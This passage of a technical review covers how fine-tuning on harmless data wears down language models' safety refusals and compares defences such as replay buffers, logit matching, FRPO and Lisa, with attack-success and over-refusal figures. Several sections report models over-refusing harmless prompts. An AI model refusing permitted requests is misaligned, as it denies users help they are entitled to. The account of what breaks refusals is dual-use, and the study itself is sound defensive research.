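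*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports work by Wang, Zhang and colleagues that followed models during training. They obtained "danger directions" by fine-tuning a model on harmful answers and taking the change in its weights. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and measured how far its weights had moved along those directions.

The model moved quickly at first, reaching a distance of 6.0 while its safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. This late collapse looks like fourth-power growth, but bending should produce drift that starts slowly and speeds up, and here the drift started fast and slowed down. A simpler explanation is that refusals tolerate a certain amount of drift and then fail. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no late collapse and lost safety fairly evenly during training on Alpaca.

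A second result also suggests that first-order overlap matters more than the theory allows. Wang and colleagues scored each training example by how far a single gradient step on it would move the model along a danger direction rather than a safety direction. Training Qwen3-8B on 1,000 high-scoring Dolly examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 71.3%, against 2.6% for 1,000 low-scoring ones. When they computed the scores at a point where safety responded less to movement, the ASR for the high-scoring group fell to 38.4%. So the gradient can be used to identify which harmless examples are risky, but how well this works depends on where the gradient is measured. This isn't a direct test of the theory, since a danger direction needn't be one of the sharp directions of the safety Fisher matrix.

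### Are the sensitive directions sharp or flat?

Guo and colleagues examined the Fisher matrix before and after both safety training and fine-tuning. They agree with Springer and colleagues that a few directions dominate. In their baseline model, the single strongest direction in each block of weights held 49.1% of the measured safety curvature on average, compared with 27.1% for science questions. But safety training flattened these directions, cutting the largest eigenvalues roughly a hundredfold across most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then flattened the middle layers further and sharpened the last ones. In one matrix of the final layer, the largest safety eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold, compared with about 1.2-fold for science questions.

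Some of these changes may reflect how confident the model was in its refusals. Guo and colleagues used the "empirical" Fisher, computed on written refusals. In the one-weight model of a refusal, this equals $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. It falls a hundredfold if safety training raises that probability from 90% to 99%, then rises about elevenfold if fine-tuning lowers it to 96.7%. Confidence can't easily explain why the middle and last layers changed in opposite directions, so the layers probably also differ in some real way.

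Their causal evidence for the last layer is weaker than it looks. They copied the safety-aligned model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model at the first word of the answer, which restored 96.9% of the margin in favour of refusal. But that activation almost completely determines the scores for the first word, so copying it would restore most of the margin even if the damage had begun in an earlier layer.

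The two accounts can both be right about the shape of the safety loss, because a direction can be sharp compared with its neighbours and still be much flatter than it was before safety training. But Springer and colleagues say the weights drift into directions that are dangerous from the start, while Guo and colleagues say the directions become dangerous as the model changes. If Guo and colleagues are right, a Fisher matrix computed at the start understates the harm. They measured eigenvalues rather than angles, so their results show that sharpness changes but not whether the directions rotate.

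Fine-tuning one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Guo and colleagues' 100 low-conflict examples raised the ASR from 0% to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random ones. Choosing low-conflict examples reduced the damage but left much of it, which could be due to curvature or to directions that the conflict measure missed.

### Recomputing the directions during training

If the directions rotate, recomputing them during training can help. In the curved-valley example, recomputing at every small step keeps the model at the bottom of the valley. Recomputing ten times at even intervals leaves about a tenth of the unwanted movement, and so about a hundredth of the safety loss.

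ASCENT comes closest to testing this on refusals. When Qi and colleagues corrected the user's update without periodic recalibration, the attack success rate was 20.2 points lower than after plain fine-tuning. With recalibration every 16 steps, it was 24.4 points lower. Most of the benefit therefore remained without updating the directions. The extra 4.2 points may not all come from better directions, because each recalibration also includes a small step of safety training. The overlap between old and new directions also declined gradually, so the directions seem to rotate slowly rather than change suddenly.

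Recomputing the protected directions takes extra computation and requires the provider to keep safety prompts available throughout training. It protects only the model's current behaviour, so the provider still needs replay or another form of safety training to restore refusals the model has already lost.

### Making refusals robust beforehand

The other answer is to find safety-aligned weights that can move some distance before refusals fail. Guo and colleagues tried a version of this by using ASAM, an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss, during the user's training. The table gives the ASR of models that had extra safety training on about 10,000 examples and then started at 0%.

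| Training method | Llama: 100 examples | Llama: 5,000 | Qwen: 100 examples | Qwen: 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6% | 67.6% | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| Full fine-tuning with ASAM | 42.1% | 49.4% | 24.5% | 34.2% |
| LoRA | 11.0% | 31.2% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

ASAM helped less than LoRA, and both gave less protection with more data. The full fine-tuning runs were also unusually destructive, damaging far more than the model's refusals. Llama's score on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, fell from 63.1% to 47.2% after 100 examples and to 27.6% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

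Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, build robustness into the safety training itself. Their method, FRPO, doesn't look for flatness in the weights. It considers every set of answer probabilities $Q$ within a limited Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's own, and maximises the reward under the worst of them. This turns out to be equivalent, for a suitable $\tau$, to maximising

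$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[-\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, e^{-r(x,y)/\tau}\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and a small $\tau$ makes bad answers count for more. (The full objective also keeps the model close to its state before this training.)

If one model always gets a reward of 0.8 on a prompt, and another gets 0.9 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, the second has the higher average reward, 0.81. But with $\tau = 0.2$, FRPO scores the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.44. Later fine-tuning can easily make occasional bad answers more common, so FRPO trains the model to give almost no bad answers.

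Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either FRPO or GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that maximises average reward. The FRPO and GRPO models were similarly safe before further training, but after ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca or GSM8K, the FRPO models refused more harmful prompts than the GRPO models. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy rose from 48.7% to 56.2% after FRPO and from 48.4% to 55.5% after GRPO, so the difference in refusals wasn't simply because the FRPO models learned less. FRPO also preserved the safety reward better than GRPO combined with an optimiser that seeks flat weights.

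The clearest numbers come from a test that did not involve refusals. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a model to 73.0% accuracy on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on code. Its mathematics score fell to 42.3% after GRPO but only to 64.5% after FRPO with $\tau = 2$, and the coding scores were nearly equal (62.5% and 62.4%). The benefit varied irregularly with $\tau$, with mathematics scores of 53.6% at 0.5 and 59.3% at 0.2, so a provider would need to choose $\tau$ carefully. Sabbaghi and colleagues' rule for choosing it, based on the spread of rewards and the expected drift, gave roughly the values that worked best.

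FRPO also may explain why Guo and colleagues found flat safety directions in models that broke so easily. When a model refuses confidently, the loss looks flat at the starting weights but can rise steeply a little further away. FRPO's objective covers a whole neighbourhood around the starting model. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose the size of this neighbourhood from experiments, in which most of their 48 fine-tuning settings changed the model by a divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 per token. Beyond that range, the model's helpfulness collapsed too.

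FRPO's protection doesn't depend on the user's training procedure, as projection does, so it could also help people who download a model and fine-tune it in good faith. But someone who wants to remove the refusals has no reason to stay within the divergence FRPO allows for.

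## How many safety examples must be replayed, and which ones?

Dark Experience Replay and SafeGrad, two of the methods that kept refusals best, train on stored safety examples alongside the user's data. For a model that already refuses reliably, 50 safety examples can work nearly as well as 250. A model with no safety training needs several hundred. A badly chosen set can leave a model less safe than fine-tuning without replay.

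### Replay as an estimate of the safety loss

Ideally, a provider would add the safety loss on every relevant request to the user's loss. Experience replay estimates it from the $m$ examples in a buffer $B$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \hat{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta), \qquad \hat{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{m} \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \log p(y \mid x; \theta).$$

The average loss on a buffer of $m$ randomly chosen safety examples estimates the average loss on the full set they were drawn from. For fixed weights, this estimate is right on average and its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so going from 50 examples to 250 cuts the error by a factor of about 2.2. But training then adjusts the weights to fit the stored examples, and the model can overfit to them, so that the loss on the buffer stays low while the loss on other harmful requests rises.

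The mixing weight $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts relative to the user's task. If the provider shuffles stored examples into the user's data so that they make up a share $p$ of the total, then $\lambda = p/(1-p)$, or about 0.01 for a share of 1%. *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) instead pairs every batch of new examples with an equally large batch from the buffer, so $\lambda$ is 1 whatever the buffer's size. Buffer size and weight are therefore separate choices, though many experiments change both at once.

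*SuRe* (2025) compares replay rates while keeping everything else the same, including a buffer of 300 examples from a series of language tasks. Accuracy was 73.4% when one stored example was replayed for every two new ones, and 66.6% when one was replayed for every sixteen.

The best weight may also change during training. *MSSR* (2026) treats the benefit of a replay share $r$ as $A_t(1 - e^{-br})$ and its cost as $\mu r$, which makes the best share

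$$r_t = \frac{1}{b} \log \frac{A_t b}{\mu}.$$

If the usefulness of replay, $A_t$, falls during training, the share of replayed examples should fall too. But assuming that $A_t$ falls is risky for refusals. In Wang and colleagues' run on Dolly, Qwen3-8B's safety score collapsed late in training, when a declining schedule would have given the least protection.

### Why a small buffer can be enough

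When Chaudhry and colleagues stored a single image per class, replay improved average accuracy by 7% to 17% across four image benchmarks. On one of them, it beat A-GEM by 1.7% with one image per class and by more than 5% with thirteen. Training repeatedly on so few images risks memorising them, but they argue that the new tasks' data act as a regulariser, which keeps the network from fitting only the stored images.

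*Neural Succession* (2026) tested replay buffers of up to 1,000 examples on 20 task changes. All 20 met a 10% forgetting criterion with 325 or fewer examples, and the median was 100. The first 25 examples tended to help most where forgetting without replay was worst.

Refusals may need even fewer examples, since a single well-chosen one could repair Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Keeping an existing behaviour in use is easier than teaching it, so safety-aligned models should need less replay than base models.

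### SafeInstr: a few per cent of safety data

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) is the usual reference for how much safety data to add, and later papers call its method SafeInstr. Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 2,000 hostile questions from a public dataset as instructions and to write safe responses, then mixed 100 to 2,000 of these pairs with 20,000 Alpaca instructions. When trained without these pairs, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Adding even 100 pairs made answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the mixture) made them substantially less harmful.

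With 2,000 pairs in the safety set, the model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Its general ability scores barely changed, so a provider that ran only the usual ability tests would have missed the problem. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the safety set had too few harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

These experiments started from base models, so they show how much data it takes to teach refusals alongside general instructions, not how much it takes to keep them. Alssum and colleagues nevertheless based their default budget of 5% on this work.

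### Lisa: alternating between the datasets

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, add a penalty to each of the method's alternating phases. It pulls the weights back towards the point at which the previous phase ended:

$$\tilde{\theta}_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_t \rVert^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert \theta - \tilde{\theta}_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

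In practice, each phase stops before reaching its minimum. The default is 100 steps on safety examples and 900 on the user's data, with $\rho = 1$.

The penalty was added because alternation alone worked poorly when safety got few steps. When 10% of the examples in a film-review dataset were harmful, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 46.0% of the time with steps split equally, 48.4% with 100 steps for safety and 900 for fine-tuning, and 51.6% with no safety steps. Huang and colleagues attribute this to drift, since each phase pulls the weights far towards its own dataset.

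The one-weight model used earlier for A-GEM shows why a penalty helps. Its safety loss is lowest at $-1$ and the user's loss is lowest at $1$. If every phase runs to its minimum, alternating without a penalty ends each cycle at $1$, which erases the safety training. With the penalty, the user's phase ends at $1/(1+2\rho)$, which is 0.33 for $\rho = 1$ and 0.05 for $\rho = 10$. A strong penalty therefore brings the weight close to 0, where ordinary replay with equal weights settles.

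The ablation on film reviews suggests that most of the protection comes from the penalty. The figures are averages over fractions of harmful data from 0% to 30%.

| Version | Harmful answers | Review accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation only | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Penalty only | 32.5% | 87.0% |
| Both (Lisa) | 39.6% | 94.8% |

The penalty alone gave the safest model but limited what it learned. Alternation moves the anchor every cycle, which probably lets the weights change more and so recovers the accuracy but makes the model somewhat less safe. On harmless reviews, Lisa made almost no difference (34.9% against 34.6%) because the starting model already gave harmful answers about a third of the time. Lisa did much better in Alssum and colleagues' tests, where the starting model was far safer.

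### How much does the number matter?

Alssum and colleagues varied the size of the safety buffer when fine-tuning on GSM8K with 10% harmful data. Dark Experience Replay gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.5% with 50 safety examples, 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250. For Lisa the figures were 3.1%, 1.6% and 1.8%. Plain fine-tuning gave 76.7%, so 50 examples were enough for nearly all of the reduction. In both methods the weight on safety doesn't depend on the buffer's size, which makes this a fair test of how much variety the buffer needs. However, the experiment covers only one model and one task, and doesn't show how over-refusal changes with buffer size.

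The number of safety examples mattered far more in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, where Pham and colleagues mixed them into 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained the base version of Llama 2 7B. When the examples were chosen at random, the ASR on prompts that include jailbreaks was 50.7% with 50 examples, 14.4% with 250 and 7.1% with 1,000. Each added example also increased the weight on safety, and 50 examples in 20,000 give a $\lambda$ of only 0.0025. The base model had no refusals to preserve.

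A smaller comparison in the same work is consistent with aligned models needing fewer safety examples. With 100 random examples, harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 was 1.80 for the base version of Llama 3 and 0.83 for the instruction-tuned version. Some of that gap must reflect the instruction-tuned version's safer starting point, but we can't tell how much because there are no matching scores without safety data.

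### Scaling laws for replay

The most detailed measurements of replay quantity concern general knowledge. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, mixing in a share $p$ of the original pre-training data. The pre-training loss afterwards closely followed

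$$L_{\text{pre}} = L_{\text{pre}}^{0} + A\, \frac{D^{\beta}}{\left((1 + Bp)N\right)^{\alpha}} + E,$$

where $L_{\text{pre}}^{0}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and $N$ the number of weights. The other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with model size, and replay acts as though it made the model larger.

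For scientific papers from the arXiv archive, $B = 544$ and $\alpha = 0.74$, so a 1% share divides the middle term by about 4 and a 5% share by about 12. For mathematics problems, which differ more from the pre-training text, a 1% share divides it by about 28. Bethune and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that 1% is enough.

They measured only the loss on pre-training text, in models without safety training, so the law doesn't cover refusals. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also finds that replay largely prevents forgetting, and that the remaining forgetting depends on model capacity, dataset size and learning rates. However, it too studies general text and simple tasks such as sorting digits, rather than refusals.

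The 1% rule may not carry over to safety examples, because a small buffer of them could be repeated until the model overfits. Bethune and colleagues' main runs drew fresh pre-training text throughout, about 600,000 tokens in one example. When they limited the supply and fine-tuned for a long time, the model trained on the same tokens repeatedly, overfitted them and forgot more. The smallest supply they tried was 32,000 tokens, and a buffer of 250 refusals would be smaller still, at 25,000 tokens, if each refusal has 100.

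### Choosing by behaviour and harm category

Pham and colleagues also tested which examples help most. They used a classifier to sort the 2,483 pairs in the dataset Bianchi and colleagues released into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe but compliant answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmfulness the most, and helpfulness stayed about the same.

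Their behaviour-aware sampling uses only these refusals and spreads them over harm categories, which a language model assigns. One version draws equally from every category. Another picks the examples whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) are closest to their category's average. The table gives the ASR for the first version, a version that balances categories without selecting refusals, and random sampling.

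| Safety examples | Random | Balanced categories | Balanced categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

Selection helps most in the middle of the range. At 150 examples it is worth about as much as 50 more random ones, and by 500 the difference is within the reported uncertainty. So it's useful when safety data are scarce, but a provider that can afford a few hundred more examples may not need it. (The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data. The matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.)

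Keeping only refusals discards the helpful answers to harmless requests, and over-refusal rose with the number of examples under each of the refusal-only methods.

### Choosing what the model gets wrong

*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on models that already had safety training, adding one safety example per 100 user examples. The table gives the ASR of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over seven harmless tasks, with safety examples from two public datasets.

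| Choice of examples | BeaverTails | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Longest answers | 50.2% | 53.7% |
| Balanced categories, refusals only | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| DataRx | 13.7% | 4.3% |

Random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the attack success rate, probably because many of its "safe" answers aren't refusals, so replaying them teaches the model to engage with harmful requests. In one low-ranked pair, the question is how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the answer begins by discussing a friend who enjoys eating bugs. Selecting refusals removed most of the increase, but the rate was still higher than with no safety data, which this explanation doesn't account for.

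DataRx looks for requests that the model currently handles badly. From 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, it computes an average internal representation of each behaviour at every layer, $C_r^\ell$ and $C_c^\ell$. It scores a request with its answer by

$$s(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \left[\cos\left(h^\ell(x,y), C_r^\ell\right) - \cos\left(h^\ell(x,y), C_c^\ell\right)\right],$$

where $h^\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$ and $K$ is the number of layers. It then ranks examples by $s(x, y_{\text{safe}}) - s(x, y_{\text{model}})$, the gap between the stored answer and the model's own.

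In a simpler experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied only the choice of request. They split the Aegis prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired all of them with the same one-line refusal. In all three models, training on the prompts answered unsafely gave a lower attack success rate than training on those already refused. Part of this gain comes from new safety training, because the model answered these prompts unsafely even before fine-tuning.

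However, as the share of safety data changed, a lower ASR generally came with more over-refusal. For two of the three models, DataRx's task accuracies are identical for BeaverTails and Aegis on six of the seven tasks, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

### What the buffer leaves out

Continual-learning research suggests that small buffers can lead to overfitting and more forgetting. Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, found that replay tends to keep a network in the old task's low-loss region but risks overfitting the stored samples. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), cutting the buffer for game-playing agents from 450 million experiences to 5 million slightly increased forgetting, possibly because the agents trained on the same experiences so often.

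The other weakness is poor coverage. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adjusts the amount of replay according to how far the loss on replay data has risen, so it can react only to forgetting that appears in those data. Similarly, a provider that monitors the loss on its stored refusals will miss any forgetting that doesn't raise that loss.

Refusals show signs of both problems. Adding more Aegis examples sometimes raised the attack success rate again, which Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to overfitting to a narrow set of risks. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse such instructions. The topics were the same, so a change of phrasing was enough to reduce the protection.

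Harm categories missing from the training data seem to be less of a problem, at least with heavy training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests using only political prompts, and the rate of unsafe answers on broader safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%, apparently because the model had learned to refuse anything that looked sensitive. Measuring the attack success rate on unseen categories alone would therefore have overstated how well such narrow data works.

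That experiment trained a model to refuse rather than replaying examples during a user's fine-tuning, so it can't show what a buffer of 50 political refusals would preserve. None of the replay experiments here left a harm category out of the buffer and then tested it. Pham and colleagues' results offer a hint. Balancing the categories lowered the ASR by at most 4 points compared with choosing examples at random, but a random sample probably covers the common categories already.

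The stored answers matter as well as the requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples and reports fewer false refusals when the answers gave only the reasons for declining than when they contained a refusal statement.

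## Should a model replay written refusals or its own outputs?

To learn from a stored safety prompt, the model needs a target answer. A provider can use a refusal someone else wrote, or the safety-aligned model's own logits or generated text. Written refusals can leave a model safer than it was before fine-tuning, but they can also make it refuse many more harmless requests. A model's own outputs mostly preserve its earlier behaviour, including its faults.

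### One prompt, three targets

For a stored prompt $x$, the three targets give the losses

$$\ell_{\text{written}} = -\log p(y \mid x; \theta), \qquad \ell_{\text{logits}} = \lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2, \qquad \ell_{\text{generated}} = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta).$$

Here $y$ is the written refusal, $f_\theta(x)$ are the current model's logits, $z$ are the logits that the safety-aligned model produced before the user's training, and $\hat{y}$ is an answer sampled from the safety-aligned model.

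The losses for written and generated text have the same form, but generated text behaves more like logits. Averaged over many sampled answers,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}\left[-\log p(\hat{y} \mid x; \theta)\right] = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_{\text{safe}}}(\cdot \mid x)\, \Vert\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \text{constant},$$

so replaying a model's own answers is a noisy version of the distribution matching in SafeGrad.

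When fine-tuning begins, the model matches its original logits exactly, so the logit loss and its gradient are both zero. They grow only as the model drifts, so replaying the model's own outputs only resists change. A written refusal has a positive loss from the start, even if the model would have refused anyway, because the model would have used different words. Replaying written refusals therefore trains the model towards something new.

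### Copying on stored prompts or on the user's prompts

Dark Experience Replay (DER) comes from Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, who wanted an image classifier to keep giving its original responses to old inputs. In the form that Alssum and colleagues used for refusals, it minimises

$$L_{\text{DER}}(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z) \in B}\, \lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2,$$

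where $B$ is the buffer of safety examples. In the original method, the buffer fills up during training, so its logits come from many versions of the network. For refusals they all come from the safety-aligned model.

Buzzega and colleagues match logits rather than probabilities because converting logits to probabilities loses information. Suppose the model chooses between refusing and complying, and the logit for refusing is 10 higher. If the user's training raises the logit for complying by 5, the probability of refusing falls only from 99.995% to 99.3%. The loss on a written refusal rises by less than 0.01, but the squared difference in logits is 25. Matching logits can therefore counter the weakening of a confident refusal earlier than replaying a written refusal can. But it also penalises some changes that don't affect the probabilities, such as raising both logits by 5, which gives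 a squared difference of 50.

Li and Hoiem (2016) designed Learning without Forgetting (LwF) for image classifiers whose original training data are no longer available, so it needs no stored examples. They record the old network's outputs on the new task's images, then train the network to keep those outputs while it learns the new labels. To give small probabilities more weight, they raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescale the results to sum to 1. They use $T = 2$, which changes probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

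Alssum and colleagues match the last hidden states, $h$, instead:

$$L_{\text{LwF}}(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{user}}}\, \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{\text{safe}}}(x) \rVert^2.$$

Both methods train the model to match the safety-aligned model's outputs, DER on stored safety prompts and LwF on the user's prompts. If the user's data are mathematics problems, LwF directly constrains only how the model handles those. It protects refusals only to the extent that preserving the model's behaviour on mathematics also preserves it on prompts the model should refuse. Li and Hoiem warn that new images may be a poor sample of the old task. LwF still worked well in their experiments, but they note that another group, using a nearly identical method on different pairs of tasks, concluded that old data were necessary. On Buzzega and colleagues' image benchmarks,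 LwF did worse on average than methods that penalise weight changes, while DER was among the best methods in almost every setting.

### Switching the two signals on and off

Replay can combine written refusals and stored logits, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured what each contributes. Their loss is

$$L = L_{\text{user}} + \beta\, L_{\text{written}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{logits}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are each either 0 or 1. Setting only $\alpha$ to 1 gives DER. Setting both to 1 gives DER++, which Buzzega and colleagues also proposed.

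The buffer held 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers, all from WildJailbreak. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only prompts that the starting model handled correctly. They fine-tuned each model on three tasks in sequence (completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions). Each task had 5,000 examples, and they mixed the whole buffer into each task's data. The table gives averages over three task orders. ASR is measured on 240 HarmBench prompts. XSTest and OR-Bench-hard are sets of harmless prompts that look harmful, and their columns give the percentage of prompts refused.

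| Training | Mistral-7B: ASR | XSTest | OR-Bench-hard | Llama-3-8B: ASR | XSTest | OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Written answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Logits (DER) | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Both (DER++) | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

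Written answers almost eliminated harmful responses in both models but caused much more over-refusal. Logit matching kept both models close to where they started. Scores on the three tasks were similar under all four kinds of training. The two signals differed in the same way when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one task order with three random seeds. Gemma-2-9B-IT also showed the same pattern. Its over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose from 79.0% to 91.6% with written answers and to 82.4% with logits.

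It is less clear whether written refusals taught Mistral to recognise harmful requests or just to refuse more. One way to check is to subtract the over-refusal rate from the share of harmful prompts handled safely. With OR-Bench-hard as the harmless set, this gap was 34.9 points before fine-tuning and 32.6 after training with written refusals, so the model mostly seems to have become more likely to refuse both kinds of prompt. With the easier XSTest prompts, the gap grew from 43.1 to 71.0 points. Mistral therefore got better at telling harmful requests from fairly clear harmless ones, but not from the hardest look-alikes.

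The two signals' effects on ASR are not additive. On Mistral, written answers lowered ASR by 68.6 points when used alone, but by only 39.6 when added to logit matching. This is partly because logit matching had already lowered ASR to 46.7%, leaving less room for improvement. But DER++, which combines the two, also ended with a higher ASR than written answers alone (7.1% against 1.0%), so logit matching seems to have limited the improvement somewhat, though it also reduced over-refusal, especially on XSTest.

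Balancing harmful and harmless prompts in the buffer reduced over-refusal but made attacks succeed more often. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated Mistral's DER++ runs with equal numbers of each in two of the task orders. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, while ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%. Over-refusal was still nearly four times its starting value.

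The buffer's composition may explain some of this. Its harmful prompts were direct requests, but its harmless ones came from the "adversarial" part of WildJailbreak, where requests are written to resemble jailbreaks. A model could fit such a buffer by refusing direct requests on sensitive topics and answering those that resemble jailbreaks. XSTest and OR-Bench-hard consist largely of direct requests, so this shortcut would raise over-refusal on both. Adding direct harmless requests to the buffer would be a simple way to test this explanation.

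### Why DER looks so different in two studies

With DER, the attack success rate (ASR) was 46.7% on Mistral in this experiment but 0.5% on Llama 2 7B in Alssum and colleagues' runs on harmless mathematics data. The rates differ mainly because DER copies the starting model, and Alssum and colleagues' starting model was far safer.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's buffer contained only prompts that Mistral already handled correctly, so DER wasn't replaying bad behaviour. But it also didn't train Mistral to respond differently to other harmful prompts. Llama had the opposite fault, a tendency to refuse hard harmless prompts. Fine-tuning without replay mostly removed this tendency, but DER preserved it.

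These results also help show whether DER caused or preserved the over-refusal in Alssum and colleagues' models, which their figures left open. In the table, over-refusal after DER was never more than about five points above the starting model's rate, so much of the 8.9% to 16.1% they measured after DER was probably present before the user's training. The comparison isn't exact, because their over-refusal tests followed poisoned fine-tuning. They also describe the buffer as unsafe prompts with refusals, which would do nothing directly to preserve the model's willingness to answer harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

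So logit matching suits a provider that is satisfied with how its model behaves, while others should correct the model first.

### Does keeping the refusal direction keep the refusals?

Measuring behaviour takes many generated answers and a judge, so a provider might prefer to monitor something inside the model. One candidate is the refusal direction, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed at a fixed layer as the difference between the average activation on harmful prompts and on harmless ones:

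$$r = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They then compared each fine-tuned model's direction with the original, where a cosine of 1 means no rotation. On Mistral the cosine was 0.976 after DER, 0.718 after written answers and 0.737 after training without replay. The direction rotated by almost the same amount in the last two, but their ASRs were 1.0% and 69.6% respectively. A preserved direction suggests that the model behaves as it did before fine-tuning, and the original Mistral answered many harmful requests.

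They also removed each model's refusal direction from its activations and counted how many refusals disappeared. On Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after training with DER but only 6% after training on written answers. Llama seems to have learned from the written answers a way of refusing that doesn't depend on this direction at this layer. It may depend on another direction or layer, since the experiment tested only one of each.

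### Ten safety examples

With very few examples, matching the model's own distribution can work much better than training on written refusals. Yi and colleagues varied the number of safety examples in SafeGrad while fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B-IT on film reviews with 10% harmful data. With ten examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with distribution matching and 31.5% with the ordinary loss on written refusals. The ordinary loss needed at least 100 examples for comparable safety. Distribution matching kept the rate between 3.5% and 3.9% with 20 to 200 examples.

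Yi and colleagues explain this by the amount of information in each target. A written refusal identifies one correct token at each position, whereas the model's distribution also gives the probability of every alternative. Repetition probably matters too. Their runs used safety examples at every step for about 1,000 steps, so the model must have seen each of the ten many times. It can memorise ten written refusals, after which their loss is close to zero and they no longer constrain the model. Closely matching its own original distribution on ten prompts requires the model to keep responding to them as it did before, which leaves less room for a solution that works only on those prompts.

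Written refusals gave a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the model's own outputs in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment. This doesn't contradict Yi and colleagues' result, because the conditions differed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had 500 examples and, in Mistral, a starting model that needed improvement, while Yi and colleagues had ten examples and a starting model whose behaviour was worth copying. They didn't measure over-refusal, so their comparison covers only one side of the trade-off.

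### Letting the model write the examples

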